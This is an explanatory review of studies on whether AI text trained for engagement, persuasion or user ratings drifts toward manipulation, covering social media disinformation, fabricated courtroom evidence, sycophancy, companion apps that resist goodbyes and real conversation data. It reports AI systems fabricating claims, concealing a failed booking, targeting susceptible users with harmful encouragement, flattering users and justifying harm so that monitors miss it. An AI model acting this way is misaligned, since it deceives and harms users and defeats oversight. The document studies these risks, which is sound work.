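El and Zou's best-known result is that a 7.5% gain in social media engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. This result is for Qwen trained with text feedback, where the share of posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. The relative increase is large mainly because the starting rate was so low; the absolute increase was 3.1 percentage points. Rejection fine-tuning raised Qwen's use of populist language slightly more, by 3.3 points, but that is a relative increase of only 12.5% because the starting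 rate was 26.7%.

The starting rate also varied between experiments. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience of demographic profiles, which listed only age, sex, education, income and whether the person lived in a city. Text feedback again left Qwen with a disinformation rate of 4.79%, but the untrained model's rate was 2.70% this time, so the same final rate was an increase of 77.4%.

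Averaging relative changes across models makes the problem worse. For the original audience, the four changes in social media disinformation average +71.1%, but the average rate rose from 4.72% to 5.23%, an increase of about 11%, because Llama's fall cancelled most of Qwen's rise. Even after training, Qwen invented figures less often than Llama did.

The study measured disinformation by asking GPT-4o whether a text introduced numbers or other quantitative claims missing from the source. In one example, an article reported that a bombing in the Pakistani city of Quetta had killed at least 78 people. The untrained model's post gave no death toll, the post after rejection fine-tuning gave the correct one, and the post after text feedback said 80. Posts with more figures have more chances to get one wrong, and the measure includes errors but doesn't offset them with accurate figures. A wrong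 death toll misleads readers, but an occasional rounded number is far less serious than a campaign of deception.

People checked 20 of GPT-4o's answers for each trait and mostly agreed, though GPT-4o missed some encouragement of unsafe acts. Samples this small, in which half the texts had the trait, cannot establish GPT-4o's error rate for a trait that appears in only 2% of texts.

### Did misleading the audience win it over?

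El and Zou report that approval and dishonesty usually rose together, as we would expect if dishonesty won approval, but there were notable exceptions. After training, Llama's social media posts had a win rate 2.4 to 2.8 points above an even split against posts from its untrained version, while inventing fewer figures. Qwen's sales pitches barely gained approval from customers (0.1 and 0.5 points), yet misrepresentation rose by 57.1% after rejection fine-tuning and 39.6% after text feedback.

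Qwen's result could mean that training a model on its own sales pitches makes it less cautious, regardless of which pitches are chosen. A control model trained on randomly selected pitches would help to test this, but El and Zou compared each trained model only with untrained models and other trained models.

The results also depended on the kind of audience. With demographic profiles, populist language still rose by an average of 19.3% and misrepresentation by 18.0%, but election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell by 5.7%. El and Zou suggest that populism and exaggerated marketing appeal to almost everyone, while other harmful traits may work only on people with particular views or experiences.

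They also tested one result on real people. Participants read pairs of sales pitches, one from a trained model and one from its untrained version, and picked the one that would make them more likely to buy. They chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. That is 6.2 points above an even split, close to the 5.9-point gain in the simulation. The result is less certain than the statistical test implies, because the test treated all 925 choices as independent when only 38 people made them. Participants saw only the two pitches, so they had little chance of noticing an invented detail. The test covered only sales, and although it shows that the trained model's appeal carried over to people, it doesn't show that deception caused that appeal.

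For the other two tasks, the evidence comes from simulated readers, who may like a text for reasons that people would not. *Moloch's Bargain* suggests that a simulated audience may favour writing that resembles its own. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026), the choice of underlying model explained 10.2% of the variation in engagement when two models shared a simulated network, and 31.7% in more varied mixtures. *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?* (2026) warns that if a model favours longer outputs, its simulated users could quote posts more than they repost them.

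The design also leaves out much of what makes content spread. A simulated reader risks nothing by choosing which of two posts to like, whereas someone who shares a post risks their reputation and exposes the post to a new audience. No model in the experiment learned from one user's satisfaction over weeks or months, so the results cannot show whether training a model to win an audience makes it more manipulative than training it to keep a user. The results do compare the same kind of content before and after training, which is necessary to support any claim about drift toward manipulation. However, they cover only one training run on two small models that newer ones have surpassed.

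### Learning from real likes and votes

In *Characterizing AI Manipulation Risks in Brazilian YouTube Climate Discourse*, Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2025) drew their training data from a real audience, using about 2.76 million comments on Brazilian videos related to climate change. They trained one version of Llama-3-8B on comments from the most-liked 10% and another on randomly chosen comments. The second version is the kind of control that *Moloch's Bargain* lacks.

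Nobody posted the models' comments, so the researchers predicted each one's likes from those of the most similar real comment. The model trained on popular comments averaged 7.25 predicted likes, compared with 2.20 for the control. But this measure was likely to favour that model, because it was trained to write comments that resemble popular ones. Its comments were also less similar to their nearest real matches than the control's were, which makes the prediction less reliable.

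Some of what it learned may have had little to do with persuasion. In a separate test, a Portuguese language model called BERTimbau was shown random pairs of comments and correctly picked the one with more likes 88% of the time. When the comments were of similar length and the model had no information about the video, its accuracy fell to 49%, no better than guessing. Other predictors did better, but length clearly helps explain popularity on these videos.

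Dong and colleagues also trained models to express particular views about climate change.

| Model's training comments | Predicted likes (closest match) | Predicted likes (average of five closest) |
|---|---|---|
| Accept climate change | 3.23 | 3.30 |
| Deny climate change | 1.91 | 2.48 |
| Deny it in extreme terms | 2.37 | 2.83 |

Extreme denial did better than ordinary denial, which Dong and colleagues attribute to its greater detail and rhetorical intensity, but both did worse than acceptance. In this audience, selection for likes would favour comments that accept the science, while a community that already rejected the science might push its members towards extreme denial. The researchers picked the extreme model's training comments using keywords associated with denial, so it is not an example of a model becoming extreme through training for likes.

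Reddit votes offer a more direct test, because a model can learn to predict them and then reward another model for writing what voters would like. In *KARMA*, Scott and Roberts (2026) trained a small model on about 400,000 comments from 14,000 communities to predict whether a comment would score at least 40% as high as the one it replied to. The model was right 71% of the time. They then used its predictions as the reward in training six other models, once on ordinary chatbot conversations and once on Reddit conversations.

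| Trait | Models that got worse on ordinary conversations | Models that got worse on Reddit conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Toxicity | 1 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Sycophancy | 1 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

Three of the four increases in sycophancy on Reddit conversations were tiny. The summary of *KARMA* describes the loss of truthfulness as consistent across all conditions, but three models from the Pythia family became more truthful when trained on Reddit conversations. Truthfulness fell in every model trained on ordinary conversations, even though that training included no Reddit text. Those models' general knowledge scores barely changed, so the drop was not simply a loss of knowledge. Scott and Roberts conclude that Reddit's votes themselves reward popular misconceptions, but they did not train a comparison model on an unrelated reward, so the training method may also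 have contributed.

Training on social media text can have a similar effect without a reward for popularity. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) reports that models became less truthful the more they trained on posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and that training on the same amount of Reddit text reduced truthfulness about as much.

More surprisingly, toxicity and sycophancy both fell in five of the six models when training used ordinary conversations, though the fall in sycophancy could be due to chance. Votes on Reddit come mostly from onlookers, who gain nothing when a reply flatters the person it answers. A public audience might therefore reward falsehood while discouraging flattery, and a single manipulation score would not show this difference.

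Companies already train models on the responses of real audiences. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov et al., 2025) describes AdLlama, a model Meta built to suggest wording for advertisements. Meta took past advertisements that differed only in their text, recorded which version people clicked more often, and rewarded the model for writing text like those versions. In a ten-week trial with 34,849 American advertisers in 2024, click rates were 6.7% higher with AdLlama than with a model trained to imitate curated advertisements (about 3.3% compared with 3.1%). Advertisers who had AdLlama also created more variations of their advertisements, an average of about 19.9 each compared with 16.8.

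The trial measured clicks and advertisers' use of the tool, but not whether the text became more misleading. Advertisers also had to approve AdLlama's suggestions, and might reject a false claim about their own product. Meta trained AdLlama on a fixed set of past results, but the researchers propose feeding the performance of AI-written advertisements back into later training, so that selection would happen over many rounds instead of one.

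### Winning over a single listener

A model can learn to deceive when trained to persuade a single listener. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained models to persuade one simulated listener. They used records of trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, from 1674 to 1913. The model acted as prosecutor and had three turns to convince a juror, played by another model, that the defendant was guilty. It had a fixed list of evidence, which made fabrications easy to identify. Its reward was the change in the juror's stated probability of conviction, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

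After 100 training steps, models were far more persuasive with a stubborn juror who began at a 10% chance of conviction. The smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, raised this chance by 49 percentage points before training and by 86 afterwards. Over the same period, fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The fabrication carried over to conversations about houses for sale and nutrition, which the models had not trained on.

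Logical argument was also associated with larger changes in the juror's belief, and the reward did not distinguish good arguments from invented evidence. As training went on, the models became worse at identifying fabricated claims as false, even when the researchers asked them outside the trial, so they may have invented evidence without identifying it as false. This is the kind of manipulation without intent that Carroll and colleagues described for recommender systems.

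Fabrication rose more steeply here than in *Moloch's Bargain*, though the tasks, training methods and measures differ too much for a direct comparison. The result still matters for the parasite hypothesis because rewarding a model for changing someone's mind was enough to increase fabrication, even though nothing in the trial spread from one person to another. But changing a juror's mind is different from keeping a user satisfied over time, and training on users' own feedback raises separate problems.

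Not every experiment finds that rewarding results increases deception. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), a model with a business incentive to deceive had a deception rate of 51% before any further training. Training that rewarded business outcomes did not clearly raise that rate, although the estimates rose by as much as 8 points. The high starting rate left less room for an increase, and the training was limited in scale.

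Competition can also produce false claims without extra training. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) examined 2,583 emails that AI agents sent while running competing businesses, and classified 12.6% as misaligned, mostly because they contained false statements of fact. More capable models were no less likely to send misaligned emails, and agents sent them more often when they were short of stock or had just received one. Dishonesty became less common as the runs went on.

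### Keeping the appeal without the deception

The increases in *Moloch's Bargain* occurred even though the models were instructed to stay faithful to the source. Wei and colleagues gave their models more detailed guidance, defining 31 acceptable persuasion strategies and 11 unacceptable ones. This reduced bad behaviour at first, but the effect faded as the models trained on the juror's reactions. Sometimes a model correctly identified a strategy as forbidden in its written reasoning and used it anyway.

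Training the models to detect fabrications made them almost perfect at spotting invented evidence, but they still used about as many unacceptable strategies as before.

Changing the reward to penalize each unacceptable strategy worked better, reducing the number used by 56.7% in the smaller model and 55.3% in the larger one. Pressure tactics fell more than falsehoods did. The models' persuasiveness improved by only about a quarter, compared with roughly 75% and 130% without the penalty. Starting from examples of honest persuasion written by a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini, restored some of the larger model's lost persuasiveness and further reduced unacceptable strategies in both models.

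A developer can also apply such a penalty while a model is writing, without retraining it. *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (2026) combines two scoring models, one that steers a headline towards features that attract readers and another that steers it away from clickbait when it starts to resemble it. The method treats clickbait as the excessive use of legitimate features, so the developer has to decide where to set the limit.

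Companies that offer training as a service can refuse some uses. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service, the service rejected the election task as unsafe but accepted the sales and social media tasks.

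## Does content tuned to one user's satisfaction stay honest?

A post has to win over strangers, often only once, but a chatbot that someone consults every week is tested more strictly, because a person who gets bad advice can decide not to ask again. If they lose a friend or a job because of the advice, they can also warn other people and switch to a competitor. A company that depends on subscriptions should therefore lose money by misleading its users, much as a virus that spreads only through seeds does badly when its host plant does.

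This argument assumes that users can tell when a chatbot has misled them. Suppose a chatbot assures a woman that a quarrel was entirely her brother's fault, so she doesn't apologize and never finds out how he would have responded. She may rate the assurance highly because it is pleasant. Nobody else reads the conversation, so no friend can point out that the chatbot ignored her brother's side. If she comes to rely on the chatbot for comfort, she may find it hard to stop using it even when she has doubts.

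### Satisfaction now, next week and next year

Whether training on satisfaction rewards honesty also depends on when the developer measures satisfaction. Suppose a user asks a chatbot about her bad plan to open a café. If the developer trains on ratings that users give right after a reply, training will probably favor praise. If it trains on whether users return the next week, training may still favor praise, because she will return for help with the menu. The developer would have to check how she was doing a year later to find that the praise had led her to lose savings.

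Measuring whether users return catches errors that surface quickly. If a chatbot invents a train time, for example, its user is satisfied only until she gets to the station and finds no train. But this measure can miss flattery, which may take months to do damage, and it counts dependence as success. *Position* (2026) argues that short-term evaluations reward affirmation, which makes models more likely to validate questionable beliefs and encourage risky actions. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) similarly contrasts the user's next interaction with their long-term well-being.

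The argument for honesty is strongest if developers aim for the user's benefit a year later, but this is also the hardest target to train on. Developers have to wait a year for each result, and by then many other things will have affected the user's life.

### Training a chatbot on thumbs-up ratings

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) shows what can go wrong with the shortest of these targets. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. In four settings, they had it talk to simulated users played by other language models, which rated its replies positively or negatively. They trained it to produce more replies like the highly rated ones and fewer like the others, then repeated the process with the updated model.

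| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Supporting a harmful urge, such as a wish to take drugs | To encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking a ticket | Not mentioning that the booking tool had failed | To claim the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of it |
| Advice about trying something harmful | The user tried it and had a good experience | To leave out the risks so that the user went ahead |
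| Political questions | Agreeing with the user | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme with further training. Models from Google's Gemma 2 family, including one with 27 billion parameters, learned it too.

At first, all the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour. This is unrealistic for therapy, since many people would object to a counsellor who encouraged them to take drugs. The researchers therefore made most of the therapy users independent-minded and the rest gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Even when just 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to identify them from background information and encourage their harmful urges, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when the background contained no explicit statement that a user was gullible.

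Safeguards helped in some settings and backfired in others. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data did little to reduce harmful replies in therapy conversations, even when these examples made up three quarters of the data. It also improved the models' scores on standard tests, which could give a developer false confidence. In another safeguard, GPT-4o mini removed harmful conversations before each round of training. In the booking setting, this stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model instead learned to discourage users from booking, which is harder to detect.

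Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed the problem. The model that targeted 2% of users scored no worse on them than the original model. When a trained model wrote out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, so a monitor looking for stated bad intentions would usually have found none.

The researchers designed the susceptible users to reward bad advice, so the experiment shows the effect of training on such feedback but not how often real people give it. The conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, and training on longer ones was too unstable to produce clearly worse behaviour. The simulated users also couldn't switch to another chatbot, so the experiment left out the main pressure that is supposed to keep single-user content honest.

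Some evidence from real people supports this. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and others, published at about the same time, which found that training on human ratings can teach models to convince people that wrong answers are right.

### The April 2025 update to ChatGPT

Five months later, user ratings contributed to a similar problem in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind the chatbot. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

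OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether a reply is correct, safe and popular with users. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. In an early assessment, OpenAI said this signal had probably amplified the sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. Other changes, such as those to memory and the freshness of the data, may have contributed. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally.

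In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the failure to focusing too much on short-term feedback and not fully considering how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

Tests before the release had not stopped it. Automated evaluations generally looked good, and a trial suggested that the small number of users involved liked the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust users' positive response. By Sunday 27 April, the company had seen enough early usage and feedback to change the model's instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

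The quick reversal somewhat supports the idea that public feedback keeps chatbots honest, but the problem it corrected was unusually obvious. Milder flattery that users enjoyed might have gone unnoticed, especially since the people in the trial had liked the model. The episode is also weaker evidence about the effect of thumbs-up ratings than an experiment would be, because OpenAI changed several things at once.

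OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. This should reduce flattery that users eventually tire of. It may do less to reduce dependence, because people who rely heavily on a chatbot can stay satisfied with it for a long time.

### Flattery, trust and the wish to return

Sycophancy extends beyond one faulty update. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on three kinds of message: general requests for advice, Reddit posts whose writers other users had judged to be in the wrong, and statements about potentially harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. The models sided with the Reddit posters in 51% of cases and endorsed 47% of the harmful acts. On general advice, they endorsed users' actions 48% more than people did, which appears to mean a difference of 48 percentage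 points, with the models at about 87% and people at 39%.

These figures exclude replies that neither clearly endorsed nor clearly rejected what the user had done. For general advice, this left a median of 885 replies per model out of 3,027. The Reddit test left the models little room for nuance because they had to answer with a bare verdict, according to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint. The community had blamed the poster in all 2,000 cases, so any disagreement with the community counted as flattery. The researchers tested the models between March and August 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

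Three experiments with 2,405 Americans measured the effects of flattery. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot over eight exchanges. The researchers told one version of the chatbot to treat the participant's actions as justified and another to treat them as unjustified.

Participants who talked to the approving version rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale and were 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship. They still rated its replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again.

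In another experiment, participants trusted advice less when they thought it came from an AI rather than a person, but it influenced them just as much. Those who saw their adviser as objective were influenced more. In the preprint, participants described the approving chatbot as objective or fair about as often as the disapproving one.

The experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral version, partly because participants often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may come from people disliking criticism rather than liking flattery. The claim about dependence also rests on participants' stated intentions after a single session. None of the experiments tracked whether they returned or what later happened to their relationships. But the results are evidence against relying on users to leave a flattering AI, because participants said they would rather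 return to the version that made them less willing to apologise.

The problem may be greatest for people who are upset. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) found that models become more sycophantic when a message includes emotional context. It warns that users who feel understood are more likely to keep talking, disclose more and eventually defer to the model's judgement.

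### Companion apps that resist goodbyes

Companion apps offer users a chatbot friend or partner, and many earn more when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied what happens when a user tries to leave. The researchers first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three collections of conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% included a farewell, and longer conversations were more likely to include one.

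They then audited six popular companion apps, with GPT-4o playing the user. After four exchanges, GPT-4o said goodbye. They collected 200 replies to these goodbyes from each app, and two of the researchers judged whether each reply was manipulative.

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
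| Flourish | 0% |

The first five apps averaged 37.4%. Flourish is a wellness app that operates as a public benefit corporation, so its result suggests that companion chatbots don't have to manipulate people to keep them talking. The audit does not show that the other companies trained their chatbots to manipulate users. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers chose from popular characters, and users create many of the characters on Character.ai, so some of the manipulation may reflect which characters users like.

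De Freitas and colleagues measured the effect of these tactics by having 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion replied with either a friendly farewell or one of five manipulative messages from the audit. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read the same manipulative messages, or a neutral farewell, from a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

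| Companion's reply | Average time stayed (seconds) | Further messages sent | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| Has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm in role play | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Complains that it didn't get an answer | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| Says it needs the user | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

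All five tactics made people stay longer, but not because they were enjoying themselves. In 250 conversations where participants kept writing after a manipulative message, about three quarters of the participants repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% replied politely, as if trying not to hurt the chatbot's feelings. Curiosity drove the response to the hint about one more thing. Anger led people to send more messages but didn't clearly make them stay longer.

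The hint kept people longest and did not increase their intention to quit, even though they rated it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell. Grabbing the user's arm or claiming to need them made people much more inclined to leave the app. A developer who selected replies by how many extra minutes users stayed could end up with all of these tactics. One who selected by whether users returned the next week would probably drop the clingy and threatening replies but could keep the hint. This fits the version of the small model of manipulation and retention in which stronger manipulation drives users away but mild manipulation does not.

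However, people's intentions after reading one message are only a rough guide to what they would do. De Freitas and colleagues also note that many companion apps have very long sessions but lose many users over time, although people may leave for reasons other than manipulation.

In these experiments, guilt did not explain why anyone stayed. It might matter more in relationships that last months, although the hint had the same effect after 15 minutes of talking as after five. According to Harvard's summary of a later paper, companions seem to need care as well as provide it, so users can start to feel responsible for the chatbot's feelings.

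### How users rated real conversations

Simulated users and short experiments cannot show how often any of this happens in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, using a tool that classified and summarised them without showing the researchers the raw text. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The team looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, hand over moral judgements, or let the chatbot make personal decisions for them.

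Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, though rates were higher for topics such as relationships and health. In the risky conversations about beliefs, Claude most often agreed too readily, sometimes replying "CONFIRMED" to stories of persecution or claims of a grand spiritual identity. It seldom made things up. The risk grew over the course of most of these conversations. *Position* describes similar reports of people who were frightened by what they were experiencing, while the chatbot kept affirming their interpretation instead of suggesting ordinary explanations.

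Users usually asked for this agreement and built on it, so some of what the researchers counted is not clearly manipulation. If a man asks Claude to write a message to his ex-girlfriend and sends it unchanged, he has handed over a personal decision, but Claude has not necessarily bypassed his judgement. Agreeing with someone's delusion is closer to manipulation because it exploits their wish to be right.

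The researchers also examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated. For each of the three types of risk, interactions with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were also above average when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs because of the chatbot. They were well below average when users had acted on its moral judgements or sent messages it had written, often because those users expressed regret. Users therefore seem to give low ratings when they notice harm during the conversation, but high ratings to some interactions whose harm they don't notice.

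This is only an association, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated more careful replies. The ratings also applied to whole conversations, so a user might have given a thumbs-up for good advice elsewhere in the exchange.

The proportion of rated interactions with a moderate or severe risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025, though it stayed below 10%. The rise also appeared within the riskiest topics, so a shift toward those topics cannot fully explain it. Single-user content may have become more manipulative, or the people giving ratings may have changed. For example, as models make fewer basic errors, fewer people may give ratings to complain about them, which would leave personal conversations as a larger share of the sample. Users may also have become more willing to discuss their problems.

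Developers can train chatbots using a preference model, a program that predicts which replies people will prefer, instead of raw ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested one built to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 responses to each of 360 prompts designed to invite risky replies, and the preference model chose among them. Letting it choose from more responses did not substantially raise or lower the share of risky ones. Users seem to prefer risky replies, but the preference model showed no strong preference for or against them. This result is much milder than what Williams and colleagues found with simulated ratings.

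### Who notices, and who leaves

Users can punish manipulation only if they recognise it. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, showed 34 people manipulative and neutral chatbot replies in 11 scenarios. Participants readily spotted sexual role play, apparent commercial motives and intrusions on privacy. They often missed flattery and politeness or took them for normal chatbot behaviour. Most resisted replies they considered deceptive, but a smaller group accepted or even preferred manipulation they found comforting, convenient or entertaining.

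Other users dislike flattery but still respond to it. In the interviews and focus groups for *Engagement-Optimized Care*, participants called it "glazing", and one tried to warn the others about it, but people who recognised obvious sycophancy were still drawn to it.

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who stopped using AI for emotional matters because they found it manipulative, but kept using it for practical tasks. A developer who looked only at overall return rates would count these users as satisfied.

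Flattery could even become more successful if some of the users who dislike it leave. Suppose 100 people discuss their feelings with a chatbot, and 60 of them like being flattered. If 30 of the other 40 stop having these conversations, the approval rate for flattery rises from 60% to 86% (60 of the remaining 70), although nobody has changed their mind. If the developer then trains on the remaining users' ratings, the departures will have made the chatbot more sycophantic.

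### How private manipulation differs from public manipulation

A private reply can adapt to one person's weaknesses, while most posts have to appeal to many people. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) contrasts personalised manipulation with traditional advertising or propaganda on the same basis.

The therapy experiment shows why it matters whether content is tuned to one user or shown to many. If 98 of 100 people approve of honest advice about drinking and the other two approve only of encouragement to drink, a post that gives everyone the same message gets 98 approvals if it is honest and two if it encourages drinking. A chatbot that can tell these people apart gets all 100 by encouraging only the two who want it. Public content therefore gives vulnerable people some protection when most of the audience prefers honesty, but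 not when most of the audience enjoys something manipulative, such as an unfair attack on a political opponent.

Paid raters provide similar protection during training. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the rater who will judge its reply, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. When users rate their own conversations, the model has information about the person giving the rating.

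Public posts and private replies also appeal to different emotions. Political posts gain shares by attacking the other side, while private replies gain approval by making one user feel right or special. But private flattery can include hostility too. In some of the conversations Sharma and colleagues studied, Claude called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and praised confrontational tactics against neighbours and relatives. Cheng and colleagues found that flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. A partner may never learn what the chatbot wrote, and so may be unable to answer it the way a public figure can answer an unfair post.

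Private manipulation occasionally reaches an audience. One participant in De Freitas and colleagues' second study posted a screenshot of the chatbot's goodbye on Reddit, where people readily saw what was wrong, calling such messages "clingy" and "possessive" and comparing them to toxic relationships. But the participant posted it because it was strange, and a user has little reason to post a reply that just persuaded her she was right about her brother.

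## What does AI-generated content that spreads look like in practice?

On LinkedIn, posts that people write with AI get slightly more engagement than other posts by the same people, mostly because they are longer and contain fewer links. Wu and colleagues scored 995,629 posts by 420,288 authors, from June 2025 to February 2026, for AI use on a scale from 0 to 1. They compared each post with others by the same author, which they could do for 106,968 authors, to avoid confusing the effect of AI with differences between people. Posts with an AI score 0.1 higher received 1.5% more engagement on average, or about one more reaction or comment for the median post, which had 76.

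The researchers then estimated how much of this gain came from different features of the posts. For each feature, they multiplied how much it changed with the AI score by how strongly it was associated with engagement. For example, posts with an AI score 0.1 higher had 3.0% more words, and that much extra length was associated with about 0.9% more engagement, or three fifths of the gain.

| Feature | Change when the AI score is 0.1 higher | Share of the engagement gain |
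|---|---|---|
| Length | 3.0% more words | 59.9% |
| Links | 11.9% less likely | 34.0% |
| Requests for engagement | Requests to comment, share or follow 1.6% to 5.0% more likely; closing questions 6.1% less likely | 4.8% |
| Hashtags, emoji and bulleted lines | Fewer hashtags, more emoji and bullets | −3.2% |
| Sentiment | Slightly less positive | −3.1% |

Requests for engagement seemed to work but contributed little because they were rare. A request to comment was associated with about 60% more comments, but only 3.1% of posts contained one, and a score 0.1 higher raised that share by just 0.1 percentage points. The 4.8% also includes closing questions, such as "Agree?", which were associated with less engagement and were less common in AI-assisted posts. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the smaller number of closing questions accounts for nearly half of the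 4.8%, and explicit requests to comment, share or follow account for the remaining 2% to 3%.

The two features that account for most of the gain, greater length and the absence of links, are not manipulative in themselves. A longer post may contain more reasons or more padding. Leaving out links gives readers fewer ways to check a claim, but it may also raise engagement because readers don't leave for another page. The data contain no repost counts, so they cannot show whether asking readers to share a post made it spread.

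Differences between authors are larger. The fifth of authors who used AI most asked readers to share in 5.6% of their posts and to comment in 3.4%, compared with 2.2% and 1.0% for the fifth who used it least. Some of these requests are close to manipulation, such as a post that promised something that would "blow your mind" to readers who commented "TRUST". But the heaviest AI users also wrote about politics less often (1.6% of posts compared with 5.9%), and politics is the topic where hostility most helps posts spread.

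AI seems to affect the amount people write more than how well each post performs. Authors whose AI use increased wrote 22.8% more words in total in the second half of their posting history than in the first, while those whose use barely changed wrote 6.8% fewer. Even if AI-assisted posts were no more manipulative than others, readers would encounter more of them.

Readers may also be responding to AI text without knowing it. Wu and colleagues cite research finding that AI labels reduced engagement on TikTok, and that people were less willing to share headlines labelled as AI-generated, even true ones. Sharing obviously AI-generated content may therefore hurt people's reputations. The LinkedIn users mostly did not disclose their use of AI, so we cannot tell from the study how their posts would have done if they had.

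### Misleading posts on X

*Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2025) examines only misleading posts on X. Its sample comes from Community Notes, a system in which X users write corrections to posts and other users rate how helpful the corrections are. The sample contains 82,076 posts from January 2023 to January 2025 that had received a note rated helpful. According to the notes, 6,024 of these posts (7.33%) contained AI-generated content.

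On average, the AI-generated misleading posts received 16.9% more reposts, 47.8% more likes and 40.2% more views than the other misleading posts. Some of this difference could come from the posts' topics, their pictures or the accounts that posted them. After controlling for such factors, Drolsbach and colleagues estimated that AI-generated posts received 15.9% more reposts, 19.3% more likes and 12.3% more views.

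A language model, Gemma 3, judged the content of each post.

| Share of posts that are | AI-generated | Other misleading posts |
|---|---|---|
| Low in believability | 76.8% | 61.5% |
| Low in harmfulness | 38.1% | 27.6% |
| Negative in tone | 60.6% | 72.3% |
| About entertainment | 18.7% | 9.9% |
| About politics | 38.8% | 46.9% |
| About health | 3.8% | 11.2% |

The typical AI-generated post was therefore less likely to deceive people and less likely to hurt them if it did. Less believable posts also got more likes and views, as we would expect if people enjoyed them as jokes or spectacles.

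However, nobody asked X users whether they believed the posts. Gemma 3's input indicated that each post had been flagged as misleading, so it may have rated the posts as less believable than someone scrolling through a feed would. Three human coders largely agreed with its labels, but they compared posts from opposite ends of the scale, such as one with low and one with high believability, which are the easiest to tell apart.

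The results for reposts also support the parasite hypothesis more than the averages do. Posts with medium or high harmfulness got fewer likes and views than posts with low harmfulness, but more reposts. Negative posts got 26.5% more reposts than neutral ones despite 9.7% fewer views. These estimates cover all misleading posts, most of which did not involve AI. If they also hold for AI-generated posts, selection for reposts would favour the more harmful ones, even though AI-generated posts are currently less likely to be harmful.

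Every post in the study was misleading, so the results cannot show whether AI-generated posts mislead people more often than other posts do. The sample may also exaggerate how well AI-generated posts spread. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) found that AI-generated images took a median of 11.7 hours to get their first Community Note, compared with 9.4 hours for real images with misleading captions. If AI fakes need to reach more people before someone notices them, the ones that few people see are more likely to be missing from the data.

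Chrysidis and colleagues studied about 152,000 pairs of notes and posts from a later period, ending in January 2026. They called a post viral if its reposts, likes and replies put it in the top 1% for that month. AI-generated images were 1.56 times as common among viral flagged images as among all flagged images. For videos, the ratio was 1.25. So if 16% of the flagged images in a month were AI-generated, about 25% of the viral ones would be.

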